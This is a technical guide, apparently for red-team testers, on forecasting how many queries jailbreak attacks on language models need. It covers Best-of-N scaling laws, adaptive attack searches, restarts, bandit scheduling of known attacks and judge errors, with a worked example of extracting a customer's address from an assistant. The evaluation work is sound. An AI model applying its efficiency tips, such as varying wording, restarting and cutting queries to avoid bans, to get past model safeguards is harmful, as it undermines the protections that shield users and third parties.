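Fitness-level and drift bounds depend on the probability of progress at each stage of the search, which a tester can't estimate well for many attacks. The tester can instead treat attempts as independent draws, count the successes in a small pilot, and extrapolate the success curve to budgets too large to test. This method suits attacks that resample independently, such as Best-of-N (BoN).

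### One success probability or many

Suppose every attempt on every request succeeds with the same probability $p$. A request survives $N$ attempts if none of them produces a failure, so the share that survives falls exponentially, as $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$. With $p$ at 9.1 percent, only about one request in 14,000 would survive 100 attempts.

Real requests differ in difficulty. If each has its own success probability $\theta$ per attempt, the surviving share, meaning the share with no success after $N$ attempts, is the average of $(1-\theta)^N$ over the requests. Most requests with $\theta$ well above $1/N$ have succeeded by then and most with $\theta$ well below it have not, so the surviving share is roughly the share with $\theta < 1/N$. If the share of requests with $\theta$ below a small threshold $x$ is proportional to $x^\alpha$, the surviving share falls like $N^{-\alpha}$, a power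 law whose exponent depends on how common very hard requests are.

Feng, Liu and colleagues turn this into a forecasting method, SABER, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. Multiplying this density by $(1-\theta)^N$ only replaces $\beta$ with $\beta+N$, so the average has an exact formula:

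$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large $N$ the second fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, which gives

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The paper's simulations use $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$. With these values, the average success probability per attempt is 9.1 percent, as in the example above, but about 27 percent of requests still have not succeeded after 100 attempts, 11 percent after 1,000 and 4 percent after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the remaining share by 60 percent. Reaching a 90 percent success rate takes about 1,200 attempts per request, 95 percent takes 6,600, and 99 percent takes 370,000.

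A smaller $\alpha$ requires a much larger budget. If 27 percent of requests survive 100 attempts, reducing that to 5 percent takes about 820 attempts in total when $\alpha = 0.8$, but about 460,000 when $\alpha = 0.2$. One passage in the paper mistakenly links a small $\alpha$ to rapidly growing risk and modest budgets.

Under the Beta model, the mean hitting time $E[T]$ over all requests is the average of $1/\theta$, which is infinite when $\alpha \le 1$, even though the attack eventually succeeds on every request. Ten of the twelve distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted have $\alpha$ below 1. If the model is right, no finite bound on the mean can hold for such a mixture of requests, although one may hold for each request separately. The success curve is well defined whether or not the mean is finite.

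### How SABER performed

The test used 159 HarmBench requests and all twelve combinations of three attacks, two targets (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. Feng and colleagues sampled 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curves, then gave the method only 100 of them. From these it predicted ASR@1000 with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points. This is the average of the twelve errors in the paper's results table, although 1.25 appears in its introduction.

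The baseline had a mean error of 12.04 points. It uses each request's observed success rate as $\theta$ in $1-(1-\theta)^N$, so it predicts that any request with no successes in the pilot will never succeed. But a request with a true success probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of no successes in 100 attempts, and a 63 percent chance of at least one in 1,000.

SABER's most accurate version for large budgets starts from the success rate observed after $n$ attempts and uses only the exponent to go further:

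$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

This formula shows how uncertainty grows. Suppose 27 percent of requests survive 100 attempts and the 95 percent interval for $\alpha$ runs from 0.3 to 0.5. The forecast is then that between 2.7 and 6.8 percent will survive 10,000 attempts. The true uncertainty is larger, because this range leaves out sampling error in the 27 percent and any error in the Beta assumption.

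The assumption passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations. The other three had too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. A request might also be impossible to break with a given attack, for instance if a filter always blocks it. If a share $\pi$ of requests is impossible, the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$ instead of approaching 100 percent. A small pilot can't distinguish those requests from ones that need 100,000 attempts, and forecasts for very large budgets depend on how many of each there are.

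A pilot should usually cover many requests with a few attempts each. For $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 4$ and 10,000 queries in total, the estimate of $\alpha$ is most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. With HarmBench's limited list, the split mattered little. Pilots of about 8,000 queries had mean errors of 2.15 to 2.27 points, whether they spent 50 attempts on each of 159 requests or 200 on each of 40. Pilots a tenth of that size had errors of about 3 to 3.5 points. (The paper labels these totals 80,000 and 8,000, but its own attempt counts multiply to the smaller figures.)

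### A power law whose exponent drifts

SABER underestimated ASR@1000 in nine of the twelve combinations, and underestimates are more dangerous for a defender than overestimates. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) gives a possible explanation. It borrows a physics model of a system escaping a trap by crossing a random energy barrier. Each request has a fixed barrier $u$, and each variant of its wording adds a random barrier $v$. At the standard sampling temperature, an output is a failure with probability $e^{-(u+v)}$.

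After averaging over variants, the success probability is roughly log-normally distributed across requests. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than any power law, so the exponent rises with the budget, and each tenfold increase in budget removes a larger share of the surviving requests than the one before.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli estimates that the negative logarithm of the success probability has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. The table compares the surviving shares implied by these values with a power law that matches them at 100 and 1,000 attempts.

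| Attempts per request | Log-normal model | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The measured exponent for this model rose from 0.49 at 100 attempts to 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. The mean hitting time $E[T]$ also becomes finite, with a value of about 380 queries. Whether $E[T]$ is finite therefore depends on the hardest requests, and a small pilot provides the least information about them.

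To test the forecasts, Biroli fitted the model to up to 100 variants per request and predicted survival at up to 10,000. The predicted surviving share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models tested. A Beta distribution fitted to the same data was off by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9.

The pilot sampled 300 outputs for each variant, or 30,000 queries per request, which is three times as many as the run it predicted. This makes the comparison less useful for budgeting than it sounds. The results are good evidence for the shape of the curve, but they don't show that a log-normal model would predict more accurately than SABER from 100 queries per request.

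Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which a black-box attacker can't do. A smaller test that changed characters instead, as in BoN, supported the same form with different parameters. The targets were open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the exponents may not carry over to larger deployed models.

### Variants and repeated outputs

In the trap model, the number of variants and the number of outputs per variant are separate budgets, because repeating a variant retries the same barrier, while a new variant draws a new one. Suppose half of all variants work 20 percent of the time and the other half never work. Trying ten variants once each succeeds at least once with probability 65 percent. Trying one variant ten times succeeds at least once with probability 45 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the variant never works.

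Biroli proves that, for any given number of outputs, new variants are at least as good as repeats. A tester who pays per query should therefore change the wording every time. Repeats can make sense for an attacker who pays for computation, because the model can process a prompt once and then generate several answers. If processing the prompt takes as much computation as generating one answer, about four answers per variant is best for a typical request on the smaller Qwen model.

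### False alarms among the hardest requests

Forecasts for large budgets depend on the hardest requests, which are also where a judge tends to make mistakes. Biroli labelled 500 outputs by hand and estimated that only 14 percent of those flagged by the main judge, Granite Guardian, were harmful, compared with 79 percent for HarmBench's classifier. Among the 20 requests with the lowest success rates, only 2 of the 97 outputs that only Granite had flagged were harmful.

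On those requests, Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of outputs. At that rate, 100 harmless outputs will probably include a false alarm. If the success rate is forecast to approach 100 percent, the predicted successes may therefore be judge errors. Barriers measured with the stricter judge were much higher on the same outputs. When both judges had to agree, up to 43 of the 400 requests had no success in 10,000 attempts.

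### Why survival may start to fall exponentially

Some measured curves fall faster than a power law at large budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, attribute this to the strength of the attack. In their model, every request has some probability of a safe output, and $e^{-\mu}$ is the highest value that this probability can approach. If the share of requests close to that limit shrinks as a power with exponent $\nu$, survival after $N$ samples is approximately

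$$C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

for some constant $C$. When $\mu = 0$, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, and the result is a power law. When $\mu > 0$, even the safest request has a minimum chance of failure on every attempt, so the exponential factor eventually takes over.

They found slow, power-law growth without an attack. When they added text found by greedy coordinate gradient or AutoDAN, survival on several small open models fell much faster. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, survival stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that a strong attack on a weak model raises the minimum chance of failure above zero.

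Biroli argues that the exponential phase can come from the test list. A finite list always has a hardest request, and once that request dominates the survivors, the curve falls exponentially whatever the wider population looks like. In random subsets of the 400 requests, survival followed the population curve until the subset's hardest request dominated, which happened later in larger subsets.

That is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, whose attacks were different and stronger. Their main observation fits both accounts, because an attack that raises every success probability also lowers the budget at which the hardest request dominates, bringing it within the experiment's range. A better test would repeat their attacks on a list of requests ten times as long. The exponential phase should begin at about the same budget if the minimum chance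 of failure is real, and later if it comes from the list's limited length.

Both explanations predict that the curve ends exponentially for a fixed benchmark list, but they differ for requests outside it. If every request had a failure probability of at least 1 in 500 per query, an attack on any new request would succeed within 500 queries on average. The finite-list explanation doesn't guarantee this.

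### Forecasting rare failures in deployment

A developer may care less about one persistent attacker than about millions of different inputs, any of which might cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts this risk from the most dangerous inputs in a pilot. For each input, it estimates the probability $p$ that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. An input with $p = 0.001$ would usually pass a single test, but many such inputs in deployment can make a failure likely. If 100,000 inputs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

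The method turns each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that the share of inputs scoring above $\psi$ falls exponentially in the upper tail of many distributions. Jones and colleagues therefore fit

$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

to the ten highest scores in the pilot and extend the line. In effect, $-\log p$ for the most dangerous input shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

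Suppose $-\log p$ is 20 for the top 1 in 100 inputs (a failure probability of about 2 in a billion) and 10 for the top 1 in 1,000 (about 1 in 22,000). The method then predicts 5 for the top 1 in 10,000 (about 0.7 percent) and 2.5 for the top 1 in 100,000 (about 8 percent). A pilot of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly show no failure, but a deployment a hundred times larger would contain inputs that fail quite often.

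In the main test, another model generated 100,000 inputs for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each input would produce one specified harmful output, which is easy to compute with access to token probabilities. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a log-normal baseline. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. They are useful as warnings about rare failures, but an error this large would make a query budget nearly meaningless.

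This baseline's failure does not contradict the trap model, despite the shared name. Jones and colleagues' baseline assumes that $-\log p$ is log-normal, while the trap model assumes that it is roughly normal. The two also extrapolate in opposite directions, since the baseline's deployment forecast depends on the easiest inputs and the trap model's prediction of survival in a long attack depends on the hardest requests.

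A more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured how often a keyword appeared anywhere in sampled answers. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were right 75 percent of the time. But the test needed at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 inputs, which is at least a million queries. Stopping early on inputs that are clearly not among the most dangerous would reduce this number.

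Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to generate attacks with a cheap model or a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. In 223 settings, the forecast picked the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. Its accuracy rose to 79 percent when the options differed by more than a factor of 100. A tester could use such a forecast to rule out a very bad choice, but not to choose between similar options.

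### Searches that learn from feedback

None of these forecasts covers an attack that learns from the results of earlier queries. SABER assumes independent attempts with a fixed success probability for each request, and Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. Biroli explicitly excludes iterative attacks such as PAIR and AutoDAN. In an adaptive search, the probability that the next query succeeds can rise as the search makes progress or fall to zero if it gets stuck.

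A pilot can sometimes show whether queries behave like independent draws. The relevant measure is the share of still-unbroken requests on which the next query succeeds. With independent draws, this share can't rise over time except by chance, because the easy requests tend to be broken first. Under the Beta model, it is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+t)$ after $t$ attempts. For $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, it drops from 9.1 percent on the first attempt to 0.4 percent after 100. A clear rise means that the search is learning or that the target has changed.

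ContextualJailbreak's results include a likely example. Against gpt-oss-120B, 36 of 50 requests were still below the top score after 10 attempts, 27 after 50, and 14 after 100. The share of remaining requests that reached the top score per attempt rose from about 0.7 percent between attempts 10 and 50 to 1.3 percent between attempts 50 and 100. A power law through the first two points would have predicted about 3 more successes in the last 50 attempts, and a constant rate about 8, but there were 13. With so few requests, the rise over a constant rate could be partly luck. Still, a forecast that assumed independent draws would have been badly wrong.

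Adaptive search can save the most queries on hard requests with a graded score. In the earlier example of three changes that each had a 1 in 100 chance, keeping partial progress cut the expected number of queries from a million to 300. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used token probabilities as a graded score. They ran a random search on text added to a prompt template and reported a 100 percent success rate, with GPT-4 as judge, on a dozen models that included GPT-4o and Llama-3-Instruct-8B. Part of that success came from the template, which the researchers designed before the search and sometimes adapted to the target.

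Attackers can also combine search with sampling. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) adds beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at once, to AutoDAN-Turbo. This raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to 84.5 percent, and by 12.5 points on OpenAI's o4-mini, to 33.7 percent. Beam search uses extra computation during the attack, so these gains don't show that it is more efficient per query.

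An adaptive search does worse than resampling when its feedback is uninformative and its attempts resemble each other. It then keeps trying to cross almost the same barrier, like the tester who samples one variant ten times. This may be why BoN overtook TAP on JailbreakBench at larger budgets.

Attacks on agents may often give uninformative feedback. *IterInject* (2026) examined 90 attempts to hijack an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B. The model's internal states in successful and failed attacks were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and its outputs were confident in both. *IterInject* concludes that a sharp boundary separates refusal from compliance. If so, a search may get little sign that it is close to succeeding. But 30 of the 90 attempts partly succeeded, and in those the model was noticeably less certain, so a searcher who sees token probabilities might still be able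 to use them to guide the search.

A pilot's success rate also depends on the attacker model. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* compared more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A pilot with a weak attacker can therefore make a target look much safer than it would be against a stronger one, and extrapolating to more queries will not correct this.

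In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran fitted a saturating exponential, $a(1-e^{-bC})$ for computation $C$, to both adaptive and sampling attacks. As a success rate, this curve would mean that a share $a$ of requests is equally easy and the rest are impossible. It is a convenient summary of measured results, but it is risky to extrapolate because it allows no slow improvement on hard requests. They also found that attacks which rewrite prompts are more efficient than optimisation-based ones, but they compared efficiency in computation, and the result need not hold for target queries.

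A tester can still use SABER with an adaptive attack by treating each complete run as one draw. Runs on a given request are independent if each starts without information from earlier runs and the target does not change. The tester can then estimate $\alpha$ from several runs per request and predict the success rate after many restarts. With a limit of 100 queries per run, a pilot of ten runs on each of 100 requests could take as many as 100,000 queries. The forecast would apply only to restarts of the same 100-query search, not to a single run extended to 1,000 queries.

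## Setting and reporting the budget: a worked example

Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model, and a tester has to find out how many queries it takes to make the assistant reveal another customer's address. The company plans to repeat the test on every new release, so the tester needs a fixed budget. The case and its counts are fictitious, but the results of named studies are real.

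### Fixing the failure, the judge and the attacker

The tester adds the record of an imaginary customer to a test database. An output is a failure if it contains that customer's address. A judge model grades every output from 0 to 4: 0 for a flat refusal, 1 for general remarks about how the company stores orders, 2 for confirming that the customer exists, 3 for details of an order without the address, and 4 for the address.

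The attacker is a search algorithm that keeps one parent prompt at a time. A second language model rewrites the parent, and the tester sends the new prompt to the assistant as one query. The new prompt replaces the parent if its grade is at least as high as the parent's.

The tester has to settle these choices before the pilot, because the chance of progress depends on all of them. Here a program can confirm a failure by searching the output for the address. Most kinds of harmful output can't be checked this exactly, so the judge's errors matter much more.

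### Estimating the leaving probabilities

The leaving probability of a grade is the chance that one rewrite of a prompt with that grade gets a higher grade. The tester estimates it by dividing the number of rewrites that raised the grade by the total number of rewrites of prompts at that grade.

The pilot consists of 20 searches from different starting prompts. Each search runs until it finds a prompt with a grade of 3. The tester then rewrites that prompt 20 times without replacing it, even if one of the rewrites produces a failure.

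| Grade of the parent | Rewrites | Rewrites that raised the grade | Leaving probability | Mean queries | Queries for a 1-in-80 risk of getting stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 20 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 15 |
| 1 | 133 | 20 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 88 |
| 3 | 400 | 4 | 0.01 | 100 | 438 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 130 | 570 |

The last probability matters most and is the least certain. With 4 successes in 400 rewrites, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 2.5 percent. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of successes, or about 50 percent here. Halving that error takes 16 successes, or about 1,600 rewrites.

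The fitness-level theorem also requires the smallest leaving probability of any prompt in a grade, but the pilot measures an average. The tester should therefore check which of the 20 grade-3 prompts produced the four failures. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a failure, there would be less than a 2 percent chance that all four came from only one or two prompts.

### Computing the budget

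By the fitness-level theorem, the expected total is

$$\frac{1}{0.30} + \frac{1}{0.15} + \frac{1}{0.05} + \frac{1}{0.01} = 130$$

queries, plus one to grade the starting prompt. A budget of 130 would be too small for most purposes, because with these probabilities the search succeeds within 130 queries only about 63 percent of the time.

For a 95 percent chance of success, the tester can divide the remaining 5 percent risk equally among the four grades, which allows 1/80 for each. After $k$ queries at a grade with leaving probability $p$, the search is still there with probability $(1-p)^k \le e^{-pk}$. The bound falls to 1/80 at $k = (\ln 80)/p \approx 4.4/p$. The four values add up to about 570 queries, and unused queries from one grade carry over to the next.

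This budget is generous if the estimates are right. For independent waiting times with different leaving probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_4$, the exact formula is

$$\Pr(T > t) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} (1-p_i)^t \prod_{j \ne i} \frac{p_j}{p_j - p_i}.$$

It gives a success rate of 20 percent after 50 queries, 50 percent after 100, 81 percent after 200 and 95 percent after 331. The other 239 of the 570 queries are a reserve against errors in the pilot, and they are enough if the last leaving probability is really 0.0056 instead of 0.01. But the pilot's one-sided 95 percent lower limit is 0.0034, and at that value 570 queries succeed only about 84 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of success at that value, a tester needs about 910 queries.

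The same figures help the tester monitor a run. Buzdalov, Doerr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* that methods such as fitness levels also give the time to reach any intermediate score, with almost no extra work. Here the search should reach a grade of 1 after about 3 queries on average, a grade of 2 after 10 and a grade of 3 after 30. If it spends 88 queries at a grade of 2 without progress, either an event with about a 1 in 80 chance has happened or the assistant has changed since the pilot. The tester should then re-estimate the probabilities before spending the rest of the budget.

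### When the last step never succeeds

The developer now changes the assistant, and the tester runs a pilot on the new release. The three lower grades behave as before, but 200 rewrites of grade-3 prompts produce no failure.

If each rewrite independently succeeds with probability $p$, all 200 miss with probability $(1-p)^{200}$. This is below 5 percent for any $p$ above about 1.5 percent, so 1.5 percent is the 95 percent upper confidence limit on $p$. The mean wait for a success is $1/p$ queries, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that this attacker, once at a grade of 3, needs on average at least about $1/0.015 \approx 67$ further queries.

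The data give no finite upper bound, because they fit very small values of $p$ at least as well as moderate ones.

| True leaving probability | Chance of 200 misses in a row | Mean further queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 10,000 |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

A series of misses can put an upper limit on the chance of success, which gives a lower bound on the search time. Misses alone cannot give an upper bound on the search time, because that requires evidence that the chance of success stays above some positive value. If nobody has seen the last step succeed, the tester can therefore report that the attack is not fast, but cannot promise that any particular budget is enough.

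Running the test longer improves only the lower bound. If the tester spends another 570 queries at a grade of 3 and still finds nothing, the upper limit on $p$ falls to about 0.39 percent, so the attacker needs at least about 257 queries on average.

A tester could get a finite budget by assuming beforehand that all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After 200 misses, the search then has a 50 percent chance of success within 201 more queries and a 95 percent chance within 3,819. But the mean wait is still infinite, and these figures depend heavily on the assumption, which gives zero probability to $p = 0$.

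The 200 misses don't show that the developer's change worked, either, because at the old rate of 1 percent they would happen 13 percent of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95 percent confidence takes 299 misses in a row.

The same asymmetry appears in statistical methods for this problem. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many outputs a model can generate for a prompt before the first unsafe one. If an unsafe output has a chance of one in a million, ten samples will almost never include it. The paper therefore calibrates only a lower bound, which might hold for, say, 90 percent of new prompts from the same population. The bound remains valid even if each attempt depends on earlier ones, as in an adaptive attack, but the sampling limit for each prompt must not depend on the model's outputs. For a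 similar reason, the tester in the example should write down the limit of 570 before the run and not extend it if the grades look promising.

A tester can set an upper bound if they have many requests, most of which eventually produce a failure, and some runs continue long enough to show it. *How Efficient Is Your Agent* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) calibrates such bounds for agents that do ordinary work such as fixing software. Counting every censored run as having exceeded the upper bound makes the bounds too high, and ignoring these runs makes them too low.

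Their solution is to continue a random selection of runs up to the bound and give those runs more weight. Suppose a tester has 100 requests, sets an upper bound of 570 queries for each, and continues each run to 570 with probability 1/4. If two of the continued runs have found no failure by 570 queries, each counts four times, so the tester estimates that 8 of the 100 requests exceed the bound. If the target is at most 5 percent, the next bounds would have to be higher. But if more than 5 percent of requests can never produce a failure, no finite bound can meet that target.

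### What clean runs can show

The limit of 1.5 percent after 200 misses follows from a general rule. After $n$ independent runs that find no failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability $p$ is about $3/n$, because $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$ falls to 0.05 when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$.

Like Kaur's calculation, the rule assumes independent prompts, so it does not apply to the queries of an adaptive search. If a search found no failure in 570 queries, $3/570$ would suggest a failure rate of at most about 0.5 percent. But most of those queries may have been small variations on one prompt that had little chance of causing a failure, in which case they add little evidence beyond the first few.

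The tester can instead apply the rule to whole searches, if each search starts afresh. Ten clean searches give an upper limit of about 26 percent on the chance that the next search succeeds. Reducing that limit to 5 percent takes 59 clean searches, or about 33,600 queries at 570 per search.

Even then, the limit applies only to this attacker. A different method of attack or another rewriting model might find failures that this one missed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios for attacks on AI agents, attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time on the first turn alone. When the same attackers could see earlier responses and change their approach over 15 rounds, they succeeded against the same defenders 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the time. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them did alone.

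### One long run or several restarts

If every grade-3 prompt in the original case has the same 1 percent chance per rewrite, one long run is best. A restart would only waste the 30 queries the search needs on average to reach grade 3.

But suppose that one in five grade-3 prompts has a 5 percent chance of success per rewrite, the others never succeed, and the search cannot move between the two kinds. The average is still 1 percent, so the pilot could easily have produced the same four failures. A single run now succeeds at most 20 percent of the time, however long it is.

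The tester can solve this problem by restarting, for example by abandoning a run after 30 unsuccessful rewrites at a grade of 3 and starting again from a fresh prompt. The expected number of queries until the first failure is then the mean number of queries per run divided by the probability that a run finds a failure. If only one starting prompt in five can lead to a failure, a run uses 57.1 queries on average and finds a failure 15.7 percent of the time, which gives $57.1/0.157 \approx 364$ queries.

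| Mean queries to the first failure | All grade-3 prompts have the same chance | Only one in five can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One run without a limit | 130 | infinite |
| Restart after 30 rewrites at a grade of 3 | 215 | 364 |

Unnecessary restarts add 85 queries on average here, but a search that never restarts may never finish. The tester should plan for restarts unless the pilot clearly shows that all prompts have similar chances.

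*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much five multi-turn attacks depend on their search budgets. Each attack ran first with its original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target, then with no restarts, at most three retries per turn and at most ten interactions in total. Against GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1 to 45.9 percent. XTeaming, which can restart with a new strategy, fell from 56.6 to 31.8 percent. Crescendo, which follows one fixed strategy, stayed at about 24 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of restarts, because the other limits changed too.

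A restart doesn't necessarily need a new strategy. Zhang and colleagues also compared repeated runs of two prompt generators. Crescendo's runs differed only through random sampling, while each XTeaming run used a different planned strategy. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and the two eventually performed about equally well.

### Dividing queries among attacks

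A tester often has dozens of known attacks and too few queries to try them all. Bandit algorithms handle this by shifting queries towards attacks that have worked so far. Thompson sampling, for example, keeps a tally of successes and failures for each attack. To choose the next attack, it uses each attack's tally to draw a plausible success rate, then picks the attack with the highest draw. It often picks attacks with good records, but still sometimes tries those with few trials.

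Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, tested this approach with 70 known attacks on 15 open-weight models. Trying every attack on all 9,036 training requests would take about 632,500 queries per model, while a bandit that picks one attack per request needs 9,036. On new requests, Thompson sampling then succeeded 37 percentage points more often than choosing attacks uniformly at random. The requests were fairly easy, since an average of 44 percent succeeded without any attack.

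Shukla and colleagues also warn against a small pilot that tries all 70 attacks on the first 129 requests and keeps the most successful one. On one Llama model, such a pilot chose an attack with a success rate of only 5.1 percent on new requests, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2 percent. But they had arranged the requests in an order that would make the pilot misleading. In a random sample of 129 requests, the standard error of a success rate is at most 4.4 points, so a mistake this large would be extremely unlikely. A tester who uses such a pilot should shuffle the requests first.

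Success rates from earlier tests are a good starting point as long as the target hasn't changed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares four ways of ordering 30 attacks, with at most five attempts per request. An attempt is one application of an attack, so the number of attempts may differ from the number of queries to the target. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded against GPT-5.2, without an added defence and behind Llama Guard.

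| How the scheduler orders the attacks | No added defence (%) | Llama Guard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By old success rates | 77.0 | 19.0 |
| Old rates plus a language model's advice | 79.0 | 28.0 |
| Old rates plus Thompson sampling | 77.6 | 25.4 |
| Old rates, advice and new results | 79.8 | 34.6 |

The four methods performed almost equally well without the defence. When the defence was added, the attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the schedulers that learned from new results recovered part of the loss. In the worked example, the tester could begin testing a new release by sending each of 30 known attack prompts once. This uses about 5 percent of the 570 queries and may make the longer search unnecessary.

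A tester who wants many different failures should not simply maximise the success rate. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares two settings of a bandit that combines parts of attack instructions. The aggressive setting succeeded more often but gradually concentrated on a smaller range of attacks, while the gentler one kept its variety throughout the run.

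### Repeat scoring and false alarms

If most of the noise comes from the judge, the tester can reduce it by grading the same output several times, without further queries to the target. Grading every output equally often is wasteful. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes grading outputs more often when their scores vary more. The published version, *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, reports that this clearly beat an even split on a dataset of rated responses.

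Suppose the tester has 100 gradings for 20 outputs. The standard deviation of the grades is 1 for four outputs and 0.2 for the other 16. An even split gives each output five gradings, and the standard error for the four noisy outputs is about 0.45. If those four get 21 gradings each and the others get one each, the largest standard error is about 0.22. An even split would need 420 gradings to do as well.

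*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) extends the problem to judges with different prices and reliabilities. A cheap, noisy judge can be better value if the tester averages several of its grades. But averaging doesn't correct a judge that misreads an output the same way every time, so some outputs need a different judge or a person.

Such errors can reverse a comparison between attacks. Zhang and colleagues counted successes on GPT-5 twice, first using each attack's own judge and then requiring three judges to agree. The success rate of the Foot-In-The-Door attack fell from 71.1 to 12.0 percent, while Crescendo's fell from 24.1 to 19.0 percent. Requiring agreement can also hide real failures. If three judges each miss 10 percent of them independently, the agreement rule misses about 27 percent.

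False alarms also make a budget too small. Suppose the tester had relied on the judge alone, and the judge had wrongly assigned a grade of 4 to 0.5 percent of the rewrites at grade 3. About two of the pilot's four failures would then be false, and the true mean wait at grade 3 would be 200 queries instead of 100. A false alarm can also end a run before it finds a real failure, so the tester should check each flag at once and continue the run if the flag was wrong.

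### Counting the costs

Target queries, attacker calls and judge calls need separate totals. Suppose they cost 2 cents, 1 cent and half a cent each. If each target query takes one attacker call and one judge call, 570 queries cost about 20 dollars. If the attacker model instead writes five candidates and a filter picks one, each query costs 7.5 cents instead of 3.5, so filtering saves money only if it cuts the number of queries by more than 53 percent. An outsider who fears a ban might still accept a higher total cost to send fewer queries.

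Published attacks differ in the same way. He et al. report that ReCode averaged 7.19 attacker calls per request against GPT-5, whereas BoN uses none. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, the most successful scheduler used about 11,900 tokens per request to choose attacks for GPT-5.2, and the attacks used about 2,400. Caching covered roughly 90 percent of the scheduler's input, which reduces the price but not the number of tokens.

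The budget per success is the mean budget used per request divided by the success rate, with failed runs counted at their cap. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to evaluate a defence that makes a model reason about the user's intent before it answers. Against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN-Turbo used 3.5 attempts per request on average and succeeded on 90.8 percent of requests within ten attempts, which is 3.9 attempts per success. With the defence, it used 8.0 attempts and succeeded on 38.3 percent, which is 20.9 attempts per success. The defence therefore increased the attempts per success about fivefold, while the average attempts per request roughly doubled.

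The ratio becomes very uncertain when successes are rare. Miah and colleagues report that their defence raised the effort required for one attack by a factor of 122, but this attack succeeded on only two of 120 requests (1.7 percent). The 95 percent interval for that rate is 0.2 to 5.9 percent. With the mean budget held fixed, the factor could be anywhere from about 35 to 1,000. With no successes, the ratio is undefined, and the tester can report only a lower bound.

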